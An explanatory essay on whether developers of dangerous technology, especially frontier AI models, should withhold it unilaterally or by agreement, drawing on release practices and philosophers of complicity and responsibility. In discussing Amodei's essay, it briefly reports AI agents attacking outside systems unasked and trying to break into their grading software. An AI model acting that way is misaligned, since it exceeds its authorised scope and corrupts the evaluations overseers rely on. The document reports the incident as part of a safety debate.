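# Withholding a dangerous technology, alone or by agreement among competitors

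## What it means to hold a technology back, alone or together

A company that has built something it believes is dangerous can refuse to sell it, whatever its competitors do, or it can agree with them that none of them will sell it. OpenAI acted alone in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release its newest AI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The nearest recent case of rivals holding back together came on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and that they would not publish their methods. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies withheld research findings rather than a product.

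A developer is the company or group that builds a technology and decides whether others may use it. Withholding means not making a finished technology generally available, either permanently or for a time. A developer that withholds without any promise from its competitors practises unilateral restraint. Restraint is industry-wide if all or nearly all competing firms hold back, by agreement or in parallel. Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time, but biologists and chemical makers faced the same choice decades earlier.

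### Degrees of holding back

The strictest way to hold a technology back is never to build it. Nobody can steal, leak or misuse a model that does not exist, but nobody benefits from it either, and a competitor may build one anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) raises both objections. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and not a neutral judge of whether his company should exist, but that doesn't affect whether the objections are sound. He proposes a milder course he calls pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

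A developer can also build a model and not release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. This protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does much less about the model's own misbehaviour or what its owner does with it, since the company may still use the model internally. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A model can speed up the building of its successors whether or not it is for sale. Accidents can also happen before release. Amodei's essay discusses at length an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the software that was grading them.

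In a restricted release, a developer gives access only to chosen users. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding security flaws. It gave access to eleven partners in its Project Glasswing and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A developer can still earn income from a restricted release. Anthropic set a price for participants, though it also committed up to $100 million in free usage.

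In a delayed release, a developer withholds the technology until a set date or until a condition is met. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and studied possible harms between releases. Solaiman (2023) describes this case in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* and notes that such delays have no standard length, and that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. A developer can also widen access in stages. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains that if something goes wrong, a provider that starts with a few selected customers can update or shut down every running copy with little disruption.

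The mildest way to hold a technology back is to release it with safeguards. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic put on general sale in June 2026, has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. Unlike Mythos 5, it automatically passes certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic expected this to divert some legitimate scientific and security work too, at least at first.

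One degree of withholding can turn into another over time, so a refusal is hard to judge when it is made. Anthropic at first thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class, but less than three months later it was selling such a model to the public. Anyone assessing that restraint has to ask how much the delay helped the people patching software, which is a different question from how much a permanent refusal would have helped.

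### Servers and weights

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, or it can publish the file for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of the first approach, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of the second, known as open-weight models.

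A company can end access to a model overnight if customers reach it only through servers. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government later relented, and Anthropic planned to restore access from July 1, according to *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic could both disable and restore the models because the model files had never left its control.

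Microsoft could not shut off access to a model it released in April 2024. Its researchers published the weights of WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later because the team had skipped a required safety test. Several people had already downloaded the file, and they put it back online elsewhere, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* describes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call releases of this kind one-directional, since a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public.

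Publishing a model's weights also undoes most safeguards. A company controls the filters on its own servers, but a person who has the weights can switch such filters off or fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples) until it stops refusing. People have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). So "release with safeguards" offers fairly solid protection when a model stays on a server, but much weaker protection when anyone can download it.

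The contrast is less sharp in practice. Weights kept on a server can leak, as those of the image generator Stable Diffusion did 12 days after its makers first offered it as a hosted service. Cutting off access to a model also does not retrieve what customers have already made with it, such as working attack code. And the largest open models take so much computing power and skill to run and modify that Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the danger at the frontier. They also list benefits of openness, which lets outside researchers check a developer's claims and lets organisations with sensitive data run the model without sending that data to anyone.

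Still, whether a firm sells access to a model or publishes its weights matters a great deal for joint restraint. Suppose five of six competing firms hold back and the sixth sells access through its servers. The other five, or a government, can still try to persuade or compel it to stop. If it publishes the weights instead, other people can keep using and sharing copies whatever the firm does next.

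### Three forms of joint restraint

Firms can hold back in parallel, each for its own reasons, without any agreement. Something like this happened with AI models skilled at hacking. OpenAI, like Anthropic, came to reserve unrestricted access for vetted security researchers and for partners in government and business, and Axios reported nothing to suggest that the two had to agree on it. Parallel restraint needs no negotiation, but it lasts only as long as each firm finds it worthwhile, and any firm can stop without breaking a promise.

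A public pledge adds a promise but sets no penalty for breaking it. On September 12, 2026, the heads of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, though Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, remarked that they had yet to show they agreed on what "slow" means. The joint statement on cryptography is more concrete, because it lists things the two companies are doing, but it too gives outsiders no way to check and sets no penalty for backsliding. A company that breaks a pledge can lose its good name if the pledge was specific enough for people to notice the breach, but many pledges aren't.

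The most demanding form is an agreement with checks and sanctions. The parties agree on what each will refrain from doing, give someone the means to check compliance, and penalize defection, meaning either breaking the agreement or profiting from others' restraint without sharing in it. The agreement may set a moratorium, which is a halt for a fixed time or until the parties meet some condition, or only a limit. Amodei compares his plan to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side its deterrent.

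As a check, that plan would place embedded evaluators inside each company. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes them as outside inspectors with access like an employee's, including a badge and a company laptop. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would follow. Inspectors can detect a breach but not punish it, and Amodei looks largely to governments for penalties. He concedes that some useful forms of coordination among rivals are "legally challenging" without government support.

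### Dual use

Many dangerous technologies are dual-use, meaning that the same capability serves harmful and beneficial ends, which makes the decision to withhold them harder. Software security is a clear example. Fable 5 seems to have alarmed the White House because it could write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw in a program is real. In *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (Axios, 2026), Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, explained that such a demonstration can give an intruder the blueprint for an attack but also shows the defending team what to protect against. A developer can't easily remove the harmful use and keep the beneficial one. Anthropic attributes the hacking skill of Mythos Preview to its general ability to understand and modify complex software, which is also what programmers pay for.

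Withholding a technology can therefore do harm too. Stamos and more than 40 other security specialists signed a letter arguing that the June 2026 order hurt defenders more than attackers. Their argument relies on the claim that competing models, including Chinese ones, could already do the same thing. If so, the order took a tool from people who obey the rules while attackers still had substitutes. But if those substitutes were noticeably worse, the order may have improved safety somewhat. Most of the signatories defend systems for a living, so they know the subject, but the order also affects them more than most people.

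Restricted release is an attempt to get around the problem of dual use by giving defenders the tool first. It works to the extent that the developer can tell defenders from attackers, and it does little for small organisations that aren't given early access.

### The collective action problem

The letter's point about substitutes concerns replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if you refused. Replaceability makes restraint frustrating for a single firm. When several firms are in the same position, it creates a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all cooperated but each has reason not to.

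Two companies might each have a model that both would rather nobody sold. If one holds back while its rival sells, it loses customers and the public faces the danger anyway. If the rival also holds back, the company could have the market to itself by selling. Each therefore has a commercial reason to sell whatever the other does, so both sell, although both would have preferred that neither did. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the AI companies. The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described the same problem, saying that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

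How far competition stops firms from holding back is open to dispute. Some restraint does a firm little commercial harm, because customers don't want a model they can't trust. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that failing to do so would expose their appeals as a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies being regulated. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws, or for an exemption from antitrust law (the law against agreements between rivals that limit competition), before acting on safety. On the other hand, cooperation may have to include more than the companies now talking to one another. Amodei thinks American firms can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, because beyond that point the projects that hadn't slowed down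 would pull ahead.

### Four positions

People disagree about whether a developer should withhold a dangerous technology. Some hold that it has a duty not to release what it believes will do grave harm, whatever its rivals do. Others reply that one firm's refusal achieves too little, because another company that may care less about the harm will release the technology anyway. A third group favours conditional restraint, in which a firm holds back only if its competitors verifiably do the same. Still others object to leaving the choice to companies at all. They argue that firms with money at stake should not decide for everyone else, whether they release the technology or withhold it.

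Part of this disagreement is about values, and evidence won't settle it. A person may think it wrong to supply a weapon even when the buyer can get one from someone else. But much of it depends on facts, such as whether a single refusal keeps a technology out of use for years, for weeks or not at all, and whether anyone uses that time. Advocates of conditional restraint need joint restraint to be able to last, so it matters whether past agreements among competitors lasted, and why. They also need it to be legal, and antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing on what they will not sell. AI companies have made many promises since the summer of 2026, and how well they have kept them bears on whether the decision should be left to them.

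## The case that a developer has a duty not to release

Nearly everyone accepts that it is wrong to do grave harm to others without a very good reason. People who think a developer must not release a dangerous technology usually start from this rule, which a release can break in two ways. The product may do the damage itself, like a car with faulty brakes or the OpenAI agents that attacked outside computer systems. Or the product may work as its makers intended, and a customer may use it to hurt somebody.

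The duty is easier to defend when the product itself causes the harm than when a customer misuses it. If a carmaker knows its brakes are faulty, no other person's decision comes between the company and the victim, and few people would say it may sell the car anyway. A customer who misuses a product makes his own choice, so the company can say that he caused the harm. Defenders of the duty answer that supplying the means is also an act. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947) that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, to provide scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act".

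Still, people sell dangerous things every day without doing wrong. Dorf on Law's *When to Hold Businesses Accountable for the Bad Acts of their Customers?* (2021) gives the example of a shop owner who offers to deliver fertiliser to a customer's farm. The customer replies that he has no farm, hints at another use, and asks the owner to load it into a rental van. From then on the owner has reason to expect a bomb, and it would be fair to hold him liable. Before that he was innocent, even if he knew that people can make bombs from fertiliser.

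A company selling a general AI model is mostly in the fertiliser seller's position before the customer spoke. It knows that some of its many customers will do harm, but not which ones. Unlike the seller, though, it may know from its own tests how much its product would help an attacker, and one customer might be able to do far more damage than a van full of explosives. If so, the company could have a duty that the seller doesn't, even without knowing which customers will do harm.

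### Complicity

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks people can be responsible for a harm even if they made no difference to it, though most of us assume otherwise. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 1,000 aircraft and 8,000 crewmen took part, according to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*. The city would have burned just the same with 999 aircraft, so every crewman could truthfully say that he had changed nothing. If people were responsible only for harms they made a difference to, nobody would be responsible for the deaths.

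In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz bases accountability on what people intend. He argues that a person is accountable for what others do if they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference they make. Taking part means intending to do one's share of something done together. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, explains this with Kutz's example of a picnic for which one person buys the cheese and another the wine. The picnic belongs to both of them, even though each made only one purchase.

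This applies quite easily to people inside a company. In his chapter *Problematic Accountability*, Kutz counts employment among the common pursuits that link people in this way, so an engineer who helps build a harmful product can't excuse herself by saying that a colleague would have done the work. It applies less clearly to the company itself when a stranger misuses its product. A company that sells a model to a thief doesn't share his aim. Kutz calls helping with a wrong without intending to promote it "facilitation", and he treats it separately from wrongs that people commit together.

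Lawson would widen the principle so that knowing participation is enough, even without a shared goal. The developer then comes closer to being covered, though selling a tool may not count as participating in everything buyers do with it. An account by the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin seems to fit better. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* applies it to a researcher who improves a face recognition algorithm. On Reagle's reading, she contributes to the harm others later do with the algorithm but does not join in it, and she may or may not deserve blame. How much blame a developer deserves would then depend on what it knew and what else it could have done.

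Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that no one can be an accomplice without making a causal contribution. In his view, an accomplice makes a difference through what another wrongdoer does. This is a serious objection to Kutz's reading of Dresden, but it does less to excuse a developer whose model an attacker actually used, since the developer did contribute to that attack. If the attacker could have used a competitor's model, however, the developer may not have made a difference. Critics of lone refusals rely on this problem of replaceability.

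Even if Kutz is right, complicity needn't mean the worst kind of guilt. Levine would not accuse the Dresden crews of homicide. He thinks they owed regret, honest self-scrutiny and perhaps some effort to support peace afterwards, and that a crewman who didn't care would have something wrong with him.

### What only the developer knows

Before a release, the developer may be the only one who knows what the technology can do. Other people can't prepare for an ability they have never heard of, and legislatures can't regulate it, so only the developer can prevent the harm at that stage.

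Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of technology, argued in *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973) that power of this kind also brings a duty to try to learn as much about the effects of one's actions as their scale demands. People can never fully do this, because their ability to build things exceeds their ability to predict what those things will do. He concluded that admitting one's ignorance is part of the duty. A developer can't excuse itself by saying it never ran the tests. When Microsoft's researchers published WizardLM 2 without a required safety test, they failed in this duty whether or not the model was dangerous.

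If the trouble is that only the developer knows about the danger, though, it could give its test results to the government or publish a warning, and let others decide. That would often be better than silence, but a warning is useful only if people have time to act on it, and sometimes the details are themselves dangerous, as with the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. The developer's special knowledge is therefore a good reason to wait until others can respond, but a much weaker reason never to release the technology.

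### Harm that nobody can undo

Jonas is best known for his argument about permanent harm. He observed that older moral rules concern people who live at the same time and can see what they do to one another. Those rules rest on the assumption that nature and humanity will survive whatever anyone does. Modern technology has made that assumption false. Its effects spread across the world and into the distant future, are often irreversible, and accumulate. Later generations therefore have to act in situations that the first inventors never faced and that past experience doesn't prepare them for.

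Jonas proposed a new imperative, which in its simplest form reads "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." In his later book *The Imperative of Responsibility* he added a rule for acting under uncertainty, which Dinneen (2014) discusses in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*. The rule says that when the stakes are enormous and our predictions are poor, we should give forecasts of disaster priority over forecasts of happiness. Jonas held that we may never gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, however good the odds look. He did not think he could prove this from logic alone, because a person can prefer the present to the future without contradicting himself.

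For AI companies, the argument applies most strongly to publishing a model's weights, because a developer can't take them back. Jonas's reasoning means that a developer needs better evidence of safety before it publishes weights than before it sells access. It doesn't rule out open models in general, since most of them plainly don't endanger humanity.

Jonas wrote that his imperative addresses public policy rather than private conduct, because a private person's choices don't have effects on the scale it concerns. A company with a frontier model may well have such effects, so his reason hardly applies to it. But an argument meant for lawmakers supports legislation at least as well as self-restraint, which weakens it as a guide for companies.

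The other weakness is that releasing a technology and withholding it may both risk disaster. An AI model that could help someone start a pandemic could perhaps also help doctors stop one, in which case a preference for gloomy forecasts doesn't settle whether to release it. Such forecasts are also hard to check afterwards. Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists when the disaster doesn't come, because they raised the alarm to prevent it (quoted in *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). He had a point, but a company that withheld something harmless could also claim to have prevented a disaster.

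### George the chemist

The best-known case of a person refusing dangerous work comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J.J.C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. Poor health limits the work he can do. His wife has to work to support the family, care for their small children is hard to find, and the strain is harming the children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare.

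George says he can't accept because he is opposed to such weapons. The older chemist answers that he isn't keen on them either, but that the job and the laboratory will still be there if George refuses. He also knows that the post would then go to a man of George's age who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. He confides that he wants George to take the job partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife, whom he loves, sees nothing particularly wrong with the research. What should George do?

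A utilitarian, who judges an action by how much happiness it produces overall, would tell George to take the job, and would think the answer obvious. His family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams traces this answer to what he calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, then I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do myself, even when another person's decision comes in between.

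Williams considers whether a utilitarian could let George refuse. One might count how bad George would feel in the laboratory, but a utilitarian who thinks taking the job is right must also think those feelings mistaken, and can't consistently give them much weight. George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and he doesn't experience it as just an unpleasant sensation, like seasickness. Calling him squeamish doesn't show that his belief is mistaken. One might also hope that his refusal would set an example, but George is too obscure for that, and other people have probably made up their minds already.

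Williams's own objection is about integrity. People build their lives around certain commitments, and opposing these weapons may be one of George's. The utilitarian asks him to set it aside because someone else's eagerness has changed which choice has the better outcome. If George agreed, other people's projects, rather than his own convictions, would determine his actions. Williams thinks it is absurd to demand this of a person.

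Williams concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case, but not that outcomes are unimportant or that nobody may ever do a terrible thing to prevent a worse one. In a companion case, a visitor named Jim can save nineteen of twenty prisoners from a firing squad by shooting one himself, and Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right there. He says that thinking about integrity doesn't solve such dilemmas by itself. He wants people to take seriously, as utilitarians do not, the difference between what they do and what others do.

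It isn't clear how much of this applies to a company. A corporation has no life to build around a conviction, although its founders and employees do. Williams's argument directly supports an engineer who resigns or a chief executive who won't approve a launch, but it gives less support to the idea that the firm has its own integrity to protect. However, competitors, legislators and employees all watch what a leading AI company does, so its example could have more influence than George's.

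### Two scientists who refused

During the Second World War, Wiener designed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for the government. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter.

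Wiener valued the scholarly custom of giving information to anyone who seriously asked for it. But he wrote that the people who worked on the atomic bomb had ended by giving unlimited power to those they least trusted to use it. He thought it practically certain that someone would use any weapon whose details became known. In his view, guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would not protect Americans. He would therefore decide for himself whom to help, and he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

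Wiener admitted that his refusal would achieve little. The paper belonged to a government organisation, and he told the researcher to ask there. The man could get it with enough effort, so the protest was only "pro forma". But Wiener was pleased that the paper was hard to find, because this gave him a chance to raise the issue in public. He also sent the letter to other scientists in case they ever faced the same choice. In *Pure Science*, the socialist critic Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use. That seems fair for this one paper, but Wiener had promised to do more than withhold it.

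Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, gave up far more. He had found the idea of using his knowledge to make an atomic bomb "abhorrent" (quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*). He joined the American and British bomb project anyway, because he had persuaded himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb of its own. He explained that he never meant anyone to drop it, even on the Germans (quoted in Miller, 2005, *Leaving the Manhatten Project*).

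Rotblat described what happened next in a 1985 article, excerpted in *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up on a bomb, so he no longer had a reason to be there and asked to leave.

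The project's intelligence officers produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a Soviet spy. He showed that much of it was invented. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and a box with all his research notes and letters vanished on the way. He moved into medical physics and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

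Rotblat asked other scientists who had also joined because of Germany why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide. But forty years later, he could not promise that he himself would act differently in a similar war.

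Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb, and because he had to keep quiet, it could not set an example at the time. It is therefore hard to justify by its immediate results. On Williams's view it doesn't need that justification, because Rotblat had agreed to build a deterrent against Hitler and would not go on to build something else.

### The duty to release

Rotblat's reason for joining shows why some people think developers also have a duty to build and release dangerous technology. If an enemy may soon have a weapon, refusing to develop it can leave innocent people defenceless. The security specialists who objected to the US order against Anthropic's models made a similar complaint on behalf of defenders.

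The broader version of this argument concerns everyone a technology could help. If a withheld model would have sped up the discovery of a drug, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived. Utilitarians believe we are responsible for what we fail to prevent, so on their view the developer is as responsible for those deaths as it would be for deaths the model caused. Gardner isn't committed to utilitarianism, but he too thinks someone can become an accomplice to another person's wrong by failing to prevent it. A company that keeps a security tool from a hospital might then share responsibility when criminals break into the hospital's computers.

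Secrecy also has drawbacks. Wiener withheld his own work, but he warned that military restrictions on scientists, if they continued in peacetime, would make science irresponsible and eventually kill it. He thought limits on sharing should be as intelligent as possible, and he would not accept censorship in which he had no part.

Supporters of withholding can reply that nobody normally has a right to a new product. A company that doesn't release a drug-finding model leaves patients where they were, whereas one that releases a weapon may leave people worse off. Gardner argues, more practically, that people are usually better placed to avoid doing wrong themselves than to stop others, and that stepping in usually takes more effort and achieves less. Both replies are weak when attackers already have an equivalent tool, because withholding then mainly hurts the people defending against them.

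It also matters how a technology defends people. A nuclear deterrent protects them by threatening to kill others, and Wiener denied that guided missiles could protect civilians at all. A model that finds security flaws lets programmers repair them, which threatens nobody. So the defensive argument for such a model is stronger than the one that persuaded Rotblat. It still doesn't require a general release if a restricted one can get the model to the people who need it.

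### How much danger is enough

Almost any useful technology could contribute to some harm, so the duty needs a threshold. The simplest way to set one is to compare expected harm with expected benefit. Let *p* be the probability that a release causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, *H* the number of people it would kill, and *B* the number of lives the release would save. Withholding is better if

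*p* × *H* > *B*, or in other words if *p* > *B* / *H*.

Suppose releasing a technology would save 1,000 lives over a year but might cause a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, the developer should withhold the technology for the year only if release adds more than a 10% chance of it. If it would kill a million, an added chance above 0.1% is enough. A three-month delay would mean about 250 fewer lives saved, so if three months gave defenders time to remove the danger, an added chance above 0.025% of the larger catastrophe would justify the delay. A developer therefore needs much less evidence of danger to delay a release than to cancel one.

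Jonas would reject this calculation where the survival of humanity is at stake, because he thinks no benefit could justify that gamble. In effect, he sets the threshold at zero. Taken literally, this would forbid any technology that someone can imagine causing extinction, so a usable version of his rule has to require some evidence that it could really happen. For smaller disasters the calculation seems a reasonable guide, but its inputs are very uncertain. A new kind of technology has no record of past accidents, and the company making the estimate usually stands to profit from a low one.

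Withholding a sufficiently dangerous technology could be a developer's duty, or it could be admirable but not required, like running into a burning house to save a stranger. The answer depends largely on whether release counts as harming people or as failing to protect them from someone else. We excuse people from many duties to rescue when the sacrifice would be large, but we don't usually excuse them from the duty not to kill for that reason. Selling a technology that a criminal then misuses falls somewhere between killing and failing to rescue, and Williams himself warned that the distinction between acting and not acting no longer holds in very difficult cases.

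Whether refusal is a duty still depends partly on how much the refuser would lose. George's children would have suffered if he had refused the job, so it would be harsh to call him a wrongdoer had he taken it. Rotblat risked his reputation and changed his field, which is partly why people admire him. A rich company that would lose one product's sales has much less of an excuse. Refusal looks like a plain obligation when the developer has strong evidence of grave danger and can afford to wait, but it is closer to heroism when the evidence is thin and refusing would ruin the firm.

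### Telling moral motives from commercial ones

Companies can also have selfish reasons to hold back. Calling a product too dangerous to sell is good publicity because it makes the product sound powerful. A company may also fear lawsuits or lack the computing power to serve every buyer. People still dispute why OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 and why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. A selfish motive doesn't make a refusal harmful, but knowing the motive helps outsiders predict how long the refusal will last. For example, a company that withholds a model for lack of chips will probably sell it when more chips arrive.

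One way to judge the company's motive is to ask whether refusing to release the technology cost it revenue. It gave up little if it had no spare computing power, or if it sold restricted access at a high price to the customers who would have paid most anyway. A real loss is better evidence of sincerity, but it is imperfect because a company may accept a loss now to build a reputation it can profit from later.

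If a company states in writing, before it has a model, which test results would stop a release and what would allow the release to resume, it can't so easily invent a safety reason afterwards to suit its business. Wiener did something like this when he announced what he would not publish in future. But a company can rewrite its own rules, so a commitment is more convincing if someone outside the company can enforce it.

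A company's conviction that it shouldn't release a technology is tested hardest when a rival starts selling the same thing. The company then loses customers by holding back and can tell itself that the harm will happen anyway. If it still refuses, its conviction is probably real. But a company that gives in isn't necessarily insincere, because the rival's release may have reduced the extra harm its own would do. An honest utilitarian might release for that reason, though George would still refuse. It therefore helps to know whether the company had said beforehand that it would follow a rival.

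The conduct of Rotblat's colleagues suggests another way to check whether a stated reason is the real one. Many of them had said they were building the bomb because of Germany, but they kept building it after Germany had given up. If a company says it is withholding a model until hospitals and banks have repaired their software, it should be willing to release the model once they have. Until then, it should be willing to keep withholding the model, even after it has bought enough computers to sell access to everyone.

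## The case that one firm's refusal achieves too little

Critics of lone refusals argue that if one company withholds a technology, its rivals can still sell it, much as the older chemist told George that the laboratory would carry on without him. People who make this replaceability argument can agree that the technology is harmful, and even that it would be better if nobody released it. They deny only that one company's refusal would change anything.

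### Small contributions to large harms

The English philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his cases, according to Pomona College's course notes on the paper, *Making No Difference* (2021), is a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that somebody else will take if you turn it down. Glover judged actions by their consequences, so he accepted that an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thought people often wrongly believe they make no difference.

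People sometimes judge their own contribution against the whole problem. A donor who can't end a famine may conclude that a donation achieves nothing, though it could save someone's life. A developer makes the same mistake if it concludes that its refusal protects nobody because hacking tools will still exist.

At other times each person's share of the harm is too small for any victim to notice. Glover imagined 100 bandits who raid a village at lunchtime, each stealing one villager's plate of 100 baked beans. A week later they come back and take all 10,000 beans again, but this time each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody can taste the difference one bean makes, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover.

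Glover's principle of divisibility holds that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act should count as a fraction of that harm rather than as zero. In his example, 100 bandits each take one bean from each of 100 villagers, whose lunches are 100 beans each, so each bandit has in effect stolen one lunch. By the same reasoning, if twenty companies sell models that each make online fraud slightly cheaper, none of them can excuse itself by saying that no victim could trace a loss to its product.

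This doesn't answer the older chemist, though. A bandit who stays at home saves the villagers 100 beans in total, but only if no replacement is waiting to join the raid. A developer that expects a rival to release the same tool is like a bandit with a replacement. On Glover's view, the developer isn't wrong to release the tool if the rival would otherwise do exactly as much damage at exactly the same time.

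Some harms also stop growing after a certain point. Glover compares them to an election, where further votes for a candidate who already has a majority change nothing. Similarly, publishing a model's weights adds little harm if people can already download an equally capable model. Selling access through a server can add more, because each company's prices and filters limit what attackers can do with its model, and a second seller gives them another model to try.

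Glover also discussed indirect effects. A political party that loses supporters looks less worth voting for, and so loses more. Similarly, one release may push competitors to release sooner, and one refusal may make the next one easier. He also worried that if people came to believe it was acceptable to do terrible things whenever somebody else would do them anyway, they would find bad excuses for thinking that somebody else would. A company that expects to earn billions from a release has a motive to conclude that its competitors would release the technology anyway.

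Like Kutz, the English philosopher Derek Parfit thought an act could be wrong even if it made no difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he described a thousand torturers who together cause agony, though each only presses a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Parfit held that each torturer acts wrongly because his act belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He took the same view of two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him.

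Parfit held responsible only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Suppose two companies release the same tool, and each would have done so whatever the other did. Both are in the group. But if the second company released the tool only because the first already had, the first could have prevented the harm alone, and the second is not in the group. So a company can't excuse itself by saying that its rival would have released the tool anyway, unless it would have held back if the rival had.

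Parfit's account is about who is to blame, and it doesn't make a refusal any more useful. Critics of lone refusals mostly care about whether refusing makes anyone safer.

### How much a delay is worth

A rival may release the withheld technology on the same day or months later, so how replaceable a firm is is a matter of degree. Suppose a tool would do 10 units of harm a month for 24 months and then become obsolete.

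| What happens | Total harm |
|---|---|
| Every firm releases the tool at once | 24 × 10 = 240 |
| One firm withholds it, but a rival releases it the same day | 24 × 10 = 240 |
| A rival releases it 3 months later, and defenders do nothing in the meantime | 21 × 10 = 210 |
| A rival releases it 3 months later, and defenders use the time to cut later harm by 20% | 21 × 8 = 168 |

In the last case the refusal prevents 72 units of harm, 30 from the three months without the tool and 42 from the defenders' work. A company that withholds a tool silently therefore achieves much less than one that also tells defenders what to prepare for.

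The example assumes that the tool becomes obsolete on a fixed date. If it instead does harm for 24 months from whenever it appears, delay alone only postpones the damage. The defenders' work still reduces the total to 24 × 8 = 192, which saves 48 units.

When the company decides, it doesn't know how soon a rival will follow. If it thinks a same-day release and a three-month gap are equally likely, it can expect refusing to save half of 72 units, or 36. It should subtract whatever good the tool would have done in the meantime. Still, anyone who claims that refusing achieves nothing has to be nearly certain that a rival is ready now with an equally dangerous version.

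### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every company cares only about the public good, a dangerous technology may well be released, because the company that most underestimates the danger can release it whatever the others decide. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare a defence, or help someone make a weapon. Most of the scientists think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

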